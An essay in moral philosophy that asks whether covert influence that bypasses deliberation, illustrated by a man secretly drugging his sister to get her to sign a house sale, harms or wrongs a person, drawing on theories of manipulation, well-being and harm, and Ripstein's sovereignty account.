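# Covert Influence Without Pain: Is Bypassing a Person's Deliberation a Harm, a Rights Violation, or Neither?

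## What is covert influence, and when does it bypass deliberation?

Covert influence is influence whose workings or purpose the target is not aware of and could not easily discover. Examples include a drug slipped into a drink and a friendly conversation whose real aim the speaker conceals. Such influence can change what a person believes, wants or does without causing pain or leaving a mark on the body. Philosophers mostly discuss it as a form of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), they seldom studied manipulation in its own right until recently. It came up mainly in medical ethics, because a doctor who manipulates a patient into agreeing to a treatment may not have obtained valid consent. Worries about online technology account for much of the recent interest.

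### One signature, obtained in four ways

Suppose that Ruth and her brother Daniel own their late mother's house together, and Daniel wants Ruth to sign a contract of sale.

He could show her the estimate for a new roof and argue that they cannot afford to keep the place. This is rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons the target can weigh and reject. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) also count open incentives as persuasion. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales team to work late in summer. She persuades them if she points out that long evenings bring more customers and so more commission. She also persuades them if she offers overtime pay, because they can see what she is doing and may decide that the money is not worth it.

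Daniel could instead threaten to tell Ruth's employer about an old conviction unless she signs. This is coercion, which is influence by a threat that makes the alternatives to compliance worse. Susser and colleagues use the term somewhat more narrowly, only where the target has no acceptable alternative left. They also point out that coercion leaves the power to decide intact. The threat works only if Ruth understands it and compares her options, and she can easily explain later why she signed.

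Or Daniel could put a tasteless drug in her tea that makes her, for an hour, more trusting than she would otherwise be. Or he could arrange for the screen on which she reads the contract to flash the word "sign" too briefly for her to notice. The drug and the flashed word are both covert influence. Most people would also call them manipulation, which is roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and works by trickery, pressure or getting round the target's reasoning. (Real subliminal messages are almost certainly much weaker than their reputation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. The example simply supposes that this one works.)

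### What makes an influence manipulative?

That rough description leaves out a long dispute. The simplest account, suggested by the flashed word, is that manipulation gets people to act without engaging their reasoning at all. *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin 2014) takes two pure cases of this from earlier philosophers. Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who controls the events in another man's brain and so determines what the other man chooses. Alfred Mele imagined a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic named Beth into working harder, so that her own reasoning plays no part in the change.

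Susser and colleagues define manipulation differently, as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. In their example, you love martinis, worry about your weight, and plan to spend the evening drinking. Your friends hear of the plan and post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles, stay sober and never learn what your friends did. The articles were accurate and the decision was better by your own standards, but Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because your friends influenced your decision without your knowledge. By contrast, a smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess roughly why it is there and how it works, so the picture is not a hidden influence. It would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there to turn smokers into drinkers, even if the smoker understood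 some of the psychology involved.

On a third account, found mainly in Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996), manipulation is trickery, a wider category than lying. Werner (2024) explains the account in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. Beliefs ought to be true and relevant, desires ought to match what a person has reason to do, and emotions ought to suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what he himself thinks they should be. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he gives Othello unwarranted suspicions and misplaced jealousy as well as false beliefs. Werner objects to using the manipulator's own standards to decide what counts as manipulation. He imagines an egoist, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. When Egon influences people to serve him, he isn't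 moving them away from what he thinks ideal, so on this account he never manipulates anyone.

The trickery account also has trouble with plain pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who tells his wife to eat the food he has cooked or he will hurt himself. He wants her to eat, but he isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Such cases support an account of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this account in 1986. In their example, a patient isn't convinced that he needs a medicine but takes it because his doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly hard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers who discuss pressure think it is sufficient but not necessary for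 manipulation. If it were necessary, putting a drug in someone's tea would not count as manipulation, because the drug exerts no pressure.

Trickery and pressure look so different that it is puzzling to call both manipulation. In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle proposed that manipulation is influence that operates by inducing a mistake. A tricked person adopts a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while a pressured person chooses akratically, that is, against her own better judgment. For example, a parent who has good reason to refuse a child a new phone might give in at the tenth request. The drug in Ruth's tea also fits this account, since it leads her to trust Daniel more than her evidence warrants. The calorie articles fit badly, because it is hard to say what mistake the reader makes. Noggle's account and that of Susser and colleagues therefore appear to imply opposite conclusions about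 the friends.

Shlomo Cohen, a philosopher at Ben-Gurion University, doubts that pressure works through akrasia. His doubt seems reasonable, since the patient with the touchy doctor may soberly judge that staying on good terms is worth taking a course of pills. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) holds that philosophy still lacks a broad theory of manipulation. He proposes that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture it, and that influences are manipulative to the degree that they resemble the clearest examples. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an issue for September 2026 in which Noggle and Cohen answer each other, and comments from four more authors in March 2027.

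### Manipulation in the open, and innocent influence out of sight

The hidden-influence account comes closest to covert influence, but critics have attacked it from several sides. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. Janice feels very guilty and cancels. Mike hides neither his aim nor his method, yet the guilt trip looks manipulative. So does nagging, which is just as open. In Klenk's online example, Zaire, who works in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and tries to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

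Susser and colleagues reply that in cases of this kind, a target who cannot resist the open influence has been coerced, while one who can resist but does not has been persuaded by bad reasons. In neither case, they argue, has she lost authorship of her decision. The claim about persuasion is defensible, since Mike does give Janice a consideration that she can weigh. The claim about coercion is weaker, because Mike threatens nothing. Calling his guilt trip coercion whenever it is irresistible stretches the word to cover any strong temptation.

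Klenk's other objection, which does not depend on intuitions about guilt trips, is that if manipulation has to be successfully hidden, a lucky guess by the target can change what the manipulator has done. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would manipulate him only as long as the buyer failed to notice. Susser and colleagues could reply that the attempt to hide is enough, but they reject this because they think "manipulation", like "deception", applies only when the attempt succeeds. Klenk himself thinks the manipulator's defining fault is carelessness. The manipulator wants a certain result and does not care whether his method shows the other person any reasons there may be for it.

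Hidden influence can also be innocent. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists in an operation on you. You may not pay attention to what she does, but she isn't trying to hide it, and nobody would say that she manipulates you. The example doesn't contradict Susser and colleagues, who require that the influencer intend the influence to be hidden. But it does show that influencing you without your noticing is not, by itself, grounds for complaint.

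The requirement of intention makes it hard to say whether software can manipulate people. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) report in *Online manipulation* that most writers take manipulation to require an agent who can form intentions. On that view, a program can at most be a manipulator's tool. Yet an algorithm may test many versions of a web page and keep the ones that produce the most sales, arriving at tactics that no designer chose. Writers disagree about whether this is manipulation, but it can still be covert influence, because covertness depends on what the target knows and could find out.

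### What it means to bypass deliberation

Writers on manipulation often say that it "bypasses" reason. Taken strictly, this means that the influence produces behavior with no input from the target's reasoning, and almost no everyday influence meets that standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with Irving, who wants to change Tonya's mind, and lists ten tactics he might use, such as charming her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan, making her feel guilty, nagging her, or undermining her confidence in her own judgment. None of the ten completely bypasses Tonya's deliberation, because she still considers what to do, though with worse information or under more strain.

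Some manipulation depends on the target reasoning well. Gorin describes a presidential candidate who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The trick works only on voters who can infer that the candidate shares their values and is therefore worth supporting. In another case, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques, who believes that life without God would be meaningless and not worth living. James finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them honestly. Jacques thinks them through, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin concludes that one person can manipulate another while offering only good arguments. If he is right, no definition of manipulation in terms of bypassing can cover every case, even if "bypassing" is read loosely.

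A looser reading would cover too much. If every non-rational influence bypasses deliberation, then graphic warnings about texting while driving and a good suit at a job interview do too.

A more useful definition is that an influence bypasses deliberation when it changes what someone thinks, wants or does, and that particular change doesn't result from their weighing of reasons. In Ruth's case, the flashed word bypasses her deliberation about whether to sign. The drug bypasses only her deliberation about whether to trust Daniel. She still reads the contract and asks herself whether his figures are honest, but she does so with a trust in him that rose for no reason she weighed. A borderline case is a doctor who tells a patient that ten percent of people die under a treatment, knowing that she would have chosen it had he said that ninety percent survive. She weighs a true fact, but the wording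 changes how much weight she gives it.

Covertness and bypassing can therefore occur separately. The calorie articles had a covert purpose, but they worked through the reader's reasoning. A doctor who openly injects a resisting patient with a sedative bypasses the patient's deliberation. The hidden drug is covert and also bypasses deliberation, which is why it serves as the standard example.

### Harm, wrong and weight

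Whether Daniel's drug harms Ruth, whether he wrongs her by using it, and how much this matters compared with other bad things, such as physical pain, are separate questions. Harming someone means making them worse off or setting back their interests, while wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to that particular person, whether or not they end up worse off. A baker who opens a better shop across the street may harm the old baker without wronging him. Whether someone can be wronged without being harmed is more contested, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. People who object to being steered for their own good usually still object after learning that the steering benefited them.

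An act is pro tanto wrong if there is a moral reason against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. Suppose Tonya has resolved to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. Irving may well have acted rightly on balance, but his manipulation was still pro tanto wrong because it would have been better to find an honest way to do it. Some philosophers think manipulation is only presumptively wrong, which means that in certain settings, such as a feint in a football match, it is not even pro tanto wrong.

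A similar distinction applies to rights. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it without sufficient justification. If Tonya were instead a terrorist who had hidden a bomb, an interrogator who tricked her into revealing its location might infringe a right of hers, but he would hardly violate it with so many lives at stake. Daniel is only trying to sell a house, so if Ruth has a right against what he does, he violates it. The stringency of a right is how much good must be at stake to justify infringing it.

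The cases of interest are painless and physically harmless by stipulation. Ruth's drug causes no discomfort, damages no tissue and is gone from her body within the hour, and she never finds out about it. Few real drugs have so few side effects, but the stipulation sets aside objections to pain or injury, so any remaining objection must concern the influence itself or what follows from it. Ruth may still be worse off in other ways, for instance because she has parted with a house she would otherwise have kept.

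## Can influence that is never felt harm a person?

If Daniel's drug leads Ruth to sell a house she would have been happy to keep, nearly everyone would say it harms her, even if she never learns why she signed. But the sale might make no difference to her life, or improve it. Whether the drug still harms her then depends on what makes a person's life go well for them, which philosophers call well-being, and on how an act has to affect well-being to count as harmful.

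### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person and only pain is bad for her, where "pain" includes distress of any kind. Desire theorists hold that her life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

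Suppose that Ruth had already decided to sell, so the drug makes her more trusting but doesn't affect the sale, and she never finds out. A hedonist would say that nothing bad has happened to her. A desire theorist would say that Daniel has harmed her if, like most people, she wants nobody to tamper with her judgment, because he has frustrated that desire whether or not she knows it. The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* describes the same split among utilitarians. Classical utilitarians, who count pleasure, deny that an unfulfilled desire harms someone who never learns of it, while R. M. Hare, who counted satisfied preferences, thought that it could.

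Many desire theorists count only desires about one's own life, because of cases like one from Derek Parfit. You meet a stranger on a train, learn that she is ill and want her to recover. Years later she does, but you never hear of it. It would be odd to say that her recovery made your life go better. Ruth's desire to make her own decisions is clearly about her own life, so these theorists would count it.

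On an objective list theory, Ruth has lost a little of something good if the list includes directing one's own life, but she may have lost nothing if it includes only health, knowledge and achievement.

### Undetected betrayal

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argued that something can be bad for a person even if he never finds out about it. Suppose a man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely. If what you don't know can't hurt you, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he never suffers from it. Nagel thought it more natural to say that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad for us. If betrayal were bad for us only because discovering it makes us unhappy, as a hedonist has to say, it would be unclear why the unhappiness is reasonable.

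Hedonists have several replies. Most real betrayals are eventually discovered, or at least damage the friendship, so we may have learned to dislike betrayal in general and be unable to set that dislike aside when we imagine a case where neither happens. We also know about the betrayal when we imagine it, so we may feel the distress that the victim doesn't. And it is reasonable for a man to be unhappy when he discovers that his friends despise him, because he has learned that he can't rely on them in future.

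John Martin Fischer strengthened Nagel's case by adding someone who stands ready to stop the victim from ever finding out, so that the betrayal doesn't even carry a risk of pain. (*Death does not harm the one who dies* discusses his long dispute with David Suits over such cases and rejects the use of betrayal as an analogy for death.) Another weakness of the reply about relying on one's friends is that a dying man's distress at learning of the betrayal seems just as reasonable, even though he has no future dealings with them to worry about.

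The hedonist can still say that the friends wronged this man without harming him. We can't tell from our reaction to the story whether we are responding to a wrong or a harm. But this reply doesn't work for another of Nagel's examples, in which a man cheerfully wastes his life trying to find a way to communicate with asparagus plants. Nobody has betrayed him, so if his life has gone badly, that isn't because someone wronged him, and the hedonist has to insist that it went well.

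### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a more extreme case. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine gives you whatever experiences you would most like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, you believe it is all really happening. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He took this to show that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just to have the experience of it.

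In Nozick's example, people choose to enter the experience machine. To make it a case of covert influence, suppose that Daniel has Ruth connected while she sleeps, and that her life in the tank is slightly more pleasant than the one she would have led. A hedonist who sets aside the effects on other people has to say that Daniel has made her better off.

Hedonists can reply that people may refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own well-being, such as having children who need them. They may also doubt that it would keep working, or prefer the life they are used to. Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in a 2010 paper by reversing the story. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and then asked whether they would like to leave it. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay.

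This result weakens Nozick's argument because it suggests that attachment to one's present life partly explains the refusal. But it doesn't establish hedonism, because about half of the students would have given up a familiar life mainly because it wasn't real, and a preference for the familiar can't explain that.

### Harm as being worse off than otherwise

The most widely discussed account of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms someone if and only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Hanna (2015), who defends a version of this account, explains "otherwise" in *Harm* by comparing how well the person's life goes as a result of the act with how well it goes in the most similar possible world in which the act doesn't occur.

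Suppose we could score Ruth's well-being over the rest of her life, and that without the drug she scores 60. In one version of the story, the drug makes her sell a house where she would have spent many happy years. In a second, she was going to sell anyway at the same price. In a third, the house has a hidden fault that would have ruined her if she had kept it.

| Drug | Score without it | Score with it | Verdict |
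|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 45 | harm of 15 |
| Neutral | 60 | 60 | no harm |
| Beneficial | 60 | 70 | benefit of 10 |

The account therefore implies that Daniel harms Ruth only in the version where she loses from the sale. He acts secretly and bypasses her deliberation in all three versions, but on this account that makes no difference to whether he harms her.

These scores leave out any harm in the steering itself. Suppose that having someone tamper with your judgment is bad for you in itself, and that it lowers Ruth's score by 5 points. The neutral drug then leaves her at 55, which is a slight harm. The beneficial drug leaves her at 65, which is still a net benefit of 5. Hanna distinguishes pro tanto harm from overall harm. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because it is invasive, but beneficial overall. If steering is bad in itself, the beneficial drug is also pro tanto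 harmful but beneficial overall.

So the formula can't settle whether painless influence is harmful until we add a theory of well-being. Its defenders usually consider it an advantage that the formula can be combined with any such theory. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is an illusion. The example of Ruth gives some support to this argument, because the whole dispute about the neutral drug depends on how we score well-being.

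### Preemption and omission

The counterfactual account also has trouble with preemption, where one cause acts before another that would have had a similar effect. Suppose that if Daniel hadn't drugged Ruth, he would have blackmailed her into the same bad sale, and fear would have lowered her score to 40. The harmful drug leaves her at 45, so the account now counts it as a benefit of 5, just because Daniel would otherwise have done something worse.

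Hanna discusses a case of Alastair Norcross's with the same structure. Bobby Knight, who is in anger management, chokes a philosopher named Phil, whom he would otherwise have dismembered. Hanna argues that if Knight acted freely, we should compare the choking with what would have happened if he had not tried to hurt Phil at all, because hurting Phil was his basic intention either way. Likewise, Daniel's basic intention in both plans is to get Ruth's signature. If we compare the drug with a world in which he doesn't try to get it, she again drops from 60 to 45, so the drug again counts as a harm of 15.

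This repair doesn't help if someone else would have done the same thing. Suppose an estate agent would have drugged Ruth if Daniel hadn't. Hanna would then say that Daniel's drug isn't harmful overall, but is still pro tanto harmful because it belongs to a group of events that together leave her worse off. Seana Shiffrin (2012) rejects this way of thinking about harm in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*. She points out that killing an innocent person is harmful even if someone else would have killed her immediately afterwards. Thieme proposes another repair in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, which is to compare an act only with the alternatives relevant to the choice at hand.

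The other standard difficulty for the counterfactual account is omission. In one example, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman's change of mind harms him. Many philosophers find this absurd, because Batman has merely failed to benefit Robin. Hanna accepts the result and says the harm is small. He adds that not every failure to benefit someone counts as a harm on this account. If Batman had never thought of giving Robin anything, no event would have left Robin worse off than he would otherwise have been.

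Justin Klocksiem has tried to soften the verdict by allowing that Robin suffers a harm while denying that Batman does him harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) reply in *Doing Harm* that someone who does a thing that is a harm to Robin thereby does harm to Robin, just as someone who performs a kick thereby kicks. They also describe a version in which Batman gives Robin a very good set of clubs but would otherwise have given him an even better one. The counterfactual account implies that this gift harms Robin.

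The omission problem has an awkward consequence for covert influence. Suppose Daniel plans to slip Ruth a drug that would painlessly end her smoking, then decides he has no business doing so. If he would otherwise have gone ahead and she would have been healthier, his decision to leave her alone harms her, while drugging her would not have. Hanna could reply that we can call something a harm without yet knowing how strong the reasons against it are, and that Daniel may have much stronger reasons not to drug her. That is fair, but those reasons would have to come from outside this account of harm.

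### Feinberg: harm as a wrongful setback to interests

Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*, explains harm in terms of interests. You have an interest in something if you have a stake in it, so that you gain or lose depending on how it turns out. Wanting something isn't enough. A football fan may badly want his team to win, but unless he has bet on the match, a defeat usually spoils only his mood.

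Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) is about what the criminal law may forbid, and for that purpose he counts a setback to a person's interests as a harm only if it also wrongs that person. Andrew Jason Cohen's *Harm* (2018) illustrates this with Feinberg's example of someone so frail that a sneeze can blow him over. The fall sets back his interests, but the person who sneezed hasn't wronged him, so it isn't the kind of harm that could justify a law against sneezing.

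Feinberg classed passing pains as hurts. A stubbed toe becomes a harm only if it is severe or lasting enough to interfere with something you have a stake in. So painless influence can harm someone when a painful act does not. Daniel merely hurts Ruth if he pinches her arm, but he harms her if he uses a drug to get her out of her house without her feeling anything. Cohen instead uses "hurt" for any setback to a person's interests, including one the person never notices. In his example, Bob hurts him painlessly by preventing him from getting a raise he wasn't expecting.

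If the sale does Ruth no damage, whether the steering itself is a setback depends on which of Feinberg's two kinds of interest we consider. Welfare interests are in things people need whatever their goals are, such as health and enough money. A person has these interests even if she doesn't care about those things. The ability to judge whom to trust seems to belong here, and Feinberg's list in *Harm to Others* includes some freedom from interference. A drug that permanently destroyed Ruth's judgment would therefore harm her in any case. An hour of excessive trust is a much weaker example, since her ability returns intact. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, assumes that a person is harmed by whatever diminishes her prospects in life, and on that view too the neutral drug is probably harmless.

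Ulterior interests are interests in a person's own long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. They exist only because she wants those things, and the want has to be deep and stable. If Ruth has a settled aim of running her own affairs, Daniel sets that aim back even when the sale costs her nothing, but he doesn't if she has never cared about running them. On Feinberg's account, losing self-direction can therefore be a harm in itself, but whether a small and temporary loss is one depends on the person's goals.

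If an influence has to be wrongful before it can be a harm, we can't use its harmfulness to explain why it is wrongful. In *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, Tahzib raises this problem for the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that judgments about harm depend on earlier judgments about people's rights.

### Shiffrin: harm as a condition that opposes the will

The counterfactual account is comparative, so a person is harmed if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* contrasts this with non-comparative accounts, on which a person is harmed if she is badly off, and defends a hybrid on which either condition is enough. Shiffrin's account is non-comparative. She holds that a harm is a condition so foreign or opposed to a person that it conflicts with her will or creates a wide gap between her will and her life. On her account,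 pain is harmful because a person is forced to be aware of it, and losing a leg is harmful even if the amputation was necessary to save the patient's life.

On an account of this kind, influence can harm a person even when it also does them good. Shiffrin argues that if someone harms you to give you a benefit you didn't need, you may be glad of the benefit and still be entitled to compensation for the harm. Ruth could make the same claim about the beneficial drug, provided her condition under it is bad enough to count as harmful.

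Whether it is bad enough is less clear. Shiffrin notes that a drug can give pleasure and still be so overwhelming that the experience is alienating. Ruth's drug doesn't overwhelm her. She trusts Daniel for an hour and feels no conflict about it. But Shiffrin agrees with Nagel that a life contains more than the person is aware of, so there could be a conflict that Ruth doesn't feel. It might consist in the fact that she would object if she knew. Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, considers a similar argument about someone whose arm you break while he is unconscious. His will can oppose the injury only if "will" includes what he would object to.

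Even on this reading, Shiffrin doesn't count every loss of self-direction as a harm. She thinks we have stronger reasons to avoid harming people than to benefit them, which would be hard to explain if every obstacle to running one's own life were a harm. Whether an obstruction is a harm depends on its source, its strength, and how important the affected activity is to the person. Secretly controlling Ruth's marriage and career for years would presumably harm her, but making her more trusting for an hour before a sale she had already decided on probably wouldn't.

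Rabenberg also doubts that opposition to the will is the right test for harm. A mother who orders her child to stop playing in the mud opposes the child's will, but it would be strained to say that she harms the child. And if you break the arm of a man so depressed that he no longer wants anything, you harm him even though he has no will for you to oppose.

### The old desires or the new?

So far Ruth has misplaced her trust for an hour, but her desires haven't changed. Suppose instead that she loves her garden and the quiet, and Daniel's drug permanently makes her prefer a flat in the city. She sells the house, moves and is content. By her old desires, life in the house rates 8 out of 10 and life in the flat 3. By her new ones, the flat rates 9. The counterfactual account compares the flat with the house she would otherwise have kept, so it implies a loss of 5 if we rate the flat by her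 old desires and a gain of 1 if we rate it by her new ones. The account doesn't specify which desires to use.

If we judge harm by the person's new desires, a manipulator can avoid doing harm by being thorough. Ruth would be worse off if she still half missed her garden, but not if her love of it had completely gone. Nagel describes an intelligent man whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian can satisfy all the desires he has left, yet most people would call this a terrible misfortune for him. According to Nagel, we see the misfortune only if we consider the man's history and possibilities as well as his present state. Rabenberg uses a similar case to challenge accounts like Shiffrin's. An injury leaves a genius with average intelligence and average ambitions. Nothing in her new condition opposes her will, but the injury has clearly harmed her.

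Judging by the old desires avoids these results, but it counts too many changes as harms. A boy who wants only to be a racing driver may grow into a contented teacher, and his own teachers haven't harmed him by interesting him in history. Successful addiction treatment frustrates the craving the patient arrived with. The addict's case is easier to handle, because she wanted to be rid of the craving, and Shiffrin suggests that persistent desires a person disowns may themselves be harmful. Ruth, however, didn't want to be rid of her love of the garden.

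Feinberg combines parts of both views. He accepts that ulterior interests change when the desires they rest on change. But he holds that corrupting someone's character harms him if he already had an interest in being good. By the same reasoning, Daniel harms Ruth if she had a stake in continuing to care about her home, even though she no longer has that stake afterwards. Feinberg also accepts that bringing up a child badly doesn't directly harm the child, so long as he can still pursue his interests effectively, because he had no earlier interest in being good. Requiring an earlier interest explains why changing an adult's desires seems worse than forming a child's. It also implies that a skilled manipulator does less direct harm to people too young to have settled aims, which is hard to accept.

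We can't settle whether the drug was bad for Ruth by asking what she would want if she knew about it and could reconsider, because the answer depends on whether it is still working. She will approve of the flat if it is, and return to her old desires if it isn't. If we discount the new desires simply because Daniel produced them covertly, we assume that covert influence is bad for her instead of showing it.

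Objective list theorists can say, without choosing between the two sets of desires, that Nagel's patient and Rabenberg's genius lost abilities that are good for anyone to have. Ruth's case is harder for them, because a contented life in a flat may contain as much friendship, knowledge and achievement as one in a house. If the drug harmed her, the harm must lie almost entirely in her having no say in the change.

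### What it costs to call painless influence a harm

All of these accounts can count the harmful drug as a harm, even hedonism, since Ruth misses years of pleasure whether or not she feels any pain. The neutral drug harms her only if being steered is itself bad for her. A desire theorist can say it is if Ruth wanted nobody to meddle with her judgment, but then unfelt harms become very common. For example, the friends who planted the calorie articles would harm a reader who felt strongly about making her own decisions. An objective list theorist who values self-direction can say the neutral drug harms Ruth whatever she wants, but must then say that it also makes life worse for someone who would not have minded.

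The beneficial drug is even harder to count as a harm. On the counterfactual account, it harms Ruth overall only if being steered is bad enough for her to outweigh the 10 points she gains. Shiffrin's account doesn't require that comparison, but the intrusion must be much deeper than an hour of extra trust. So someone who thinks Daniel shouldn't drug his sister even to save her from ruin can't object on grounds of harm alone, and has to argue that he wrongs her.

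## Can influence wrong a person without harming them?

Arthur Ripstein's *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006) gives the best-known example of a wrong that does no damage. While you are out, a stranger gets into your house without damaging the lock and takes a nap in your bed. He brings his own sheets, wears clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves before you come home. You never find out, and your life goes exactly as it would have otherwise. Nearly everyone thinks he has still wronged you.

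The napper wrongs you because the bed is yours and he didn't have your permission. A desire theorist might say that he also harmed you, because you wanted strangers to stay out of your bed, but that desire wouldn't explain the wrong. You may want just as strongly that your neighbour not paint his house orange, and he doesn't wrong you by painting it.

John Gardner and Stephen Shute had already made the point with a far graver crime in *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000). They imagined a man who rapes a woman while she is unconscious, leaves no injury, and dies before he can tell anyone, so she never learns of it. Nobody would deny that what he did was seriously wrong. They inferred that the basic wrong in rape is using a person as if she were an object. The suffering that rape nearly always causes makes it worse, but the wrong doesn't depend on it. The example shows that a harmless wrong can be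 much more serious than the nap.

### Authority in place of harm

John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to restrict what people do only in order to prevent harm to others. Mill also says that each individual is sovereign over his own body and mind. Ripstein argues that anyone who takes this sovereignty seriously has to give up the harm principle. He proposes replacing it with a "sovereignty principle", on which the law may restrict people only to keep each of them independent of the others. Your body and belongings are your means for pursuing purposes that you choose. Other people can wrong you by damaging those means, or by using them for purposes you haven't agreed to. The napper wrongs you by using your bed for his own purposes, even though he doesn't damage it. A baker who opens a better shop across the street doesn't damage or use the old baker's means. The old baker keeps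 his shop and ovens, and the customers he loses never belonged to him.

Ripstein later wrote of "authority" instead of sovereignty. As Gardner explains in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, this means that what you say about your own body and property is binding simply because you say it. The napper therefore can't excuse himself by pointing out that the bed was empty. Daniel can't excuse the drug by pointing out that the sale saved Ruth from ruin either, because she had the right to decide what went into her body.

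Gardner objects that authority of this kind still needs a justification, since people often use it foolishly, as when someone in his early twenties gets a giant squid tattooed over his whole face. Gardner would defend authority over property as he defends democracy, by arguing that the system as a whole produces fewer unwise decisions than the alternatives. On that defence, Ruth keeps her authority even when she is about to make a mistake, so Daniel still wrongs her. But her authority would be less secure if secret steering by relatives regularly turned out well. Gardner adds that acting freely sometimes matters more than acting wisely, which gives her better protection.

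Authority over body and property also applies more clearly to drugging someone than to talking to them. Immanuel Kant, whose political philosophy Ripstein follows, held that merely telling people things, true or false, doesn't interfere with what is theirs, because it is up to them whether to believe it. If Daniel had won Ruth's trust with flattery, he would have used nothing of hers without permission, unless her authority covers her mind as well as her body.

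### How defenders of the harm principle reply

Gardner and Shute thought their own example was compatible with the harm principle. They held that the law may forbid a harmless act if leaving acts of that kind legal would be harmful. If strangers could lawfully sleep in any empty bed, nobody would feel secure at home. Edwards points out that there are many harm principles and that many objections work against only some of them. The nap counts against the principle that every forbidden act must itself do harm, but not against the principle that forbidding an act must prevent harm.

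This reply seems to give the wrong reason for protecting the unconscious woman, because it appeals to what would happen to other people if the law didn't protect her. It also relies on fear and insecurity, and people can be frightened or upset by conduct that wrongs nobody, such as what other adults do in private. Defenders of the harm principle don't want such feelings to justify a ban. They could count only the fear of being wronged, but then they need an account of wrongs that doesn't depend on harm.

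Feinberg argued instead that few wrongs are entirely harmless, because even the most persuasive examples of harmless wrongs usually invade an interest in liberty. For example, you have an interest in controlling who enters your house. But if a trespasser sets back that interest merely by ignoring your wishes, every trespass is a harm by definition, and again its harmfulness can't explain why it is wrong.

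Tadros (2011) concludes that the criminal law needs the ideas of both harm and sovereignty. Harm can't explain why the law may stop people from interfering with someone's self-sacrifice. Suppose Ruth has decided to give a kidney to a stranger, and Daniel secretly drugs her so that she oversleeps and misses the operation. She may be healthier as a result, but he has wronged her. But sovereignty doesn't adequately explain wrongs against people who lack the capacity for it. Hurting a baby is surely wrong mainly because of the pain, not because it overrides the baby's decisions about its life.

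The discussion so far concerns what the law may punish. Gardner and Shute defend the harm principle and Ripstein rejects it, but all three agree that an act can wrong someone without leaving them worse off. It still has to be shown that covert influence can wrong someone in this way.

### Manipulation that does its target good

A cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level because she knows that customers tend to take what they see first. This is a nudge, a way of presenting a choice that steers people without forbidding anything or making it much more expensive. It is also paternalistic, since she wants to improve her customers' health. Critics of such nudges usually object even if the customers become healthier. If manipulation were wrong only when it harmed its target, the manager could answer them by showing that her customers' health had improved.

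Defenders of nudges often reply that a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. Just before the door closes, he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the car. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse him. This answers the inevitability argument well, but it doesn't show that putting fruit at eye level wrongs anybody, because Jones's rival loses a chance at a job and the cafeteria's customers lose nothing.

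A better test is the case in which Irving manipulates Tonya into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Suppose he does it by making her feel far guiltier than she should about the friends who helped her move. She is safer and has kept to her own decision, but an honest method would still have been better. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong only when it harms has trouble explaining why, because neither method would leave Tonya worse off.

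Our unease is probably due partly to the greater risk of manipulation: Tonya might see through it, stop trusting Irving and go back after all. But suppose Irving knows that his trick will work and that she will never discover it. An honest appeal that was equally certain to work would still seem better. The reason to prefer it may be quite weak, and the example doesn't show that beneficial manipulation is a serious wrong.

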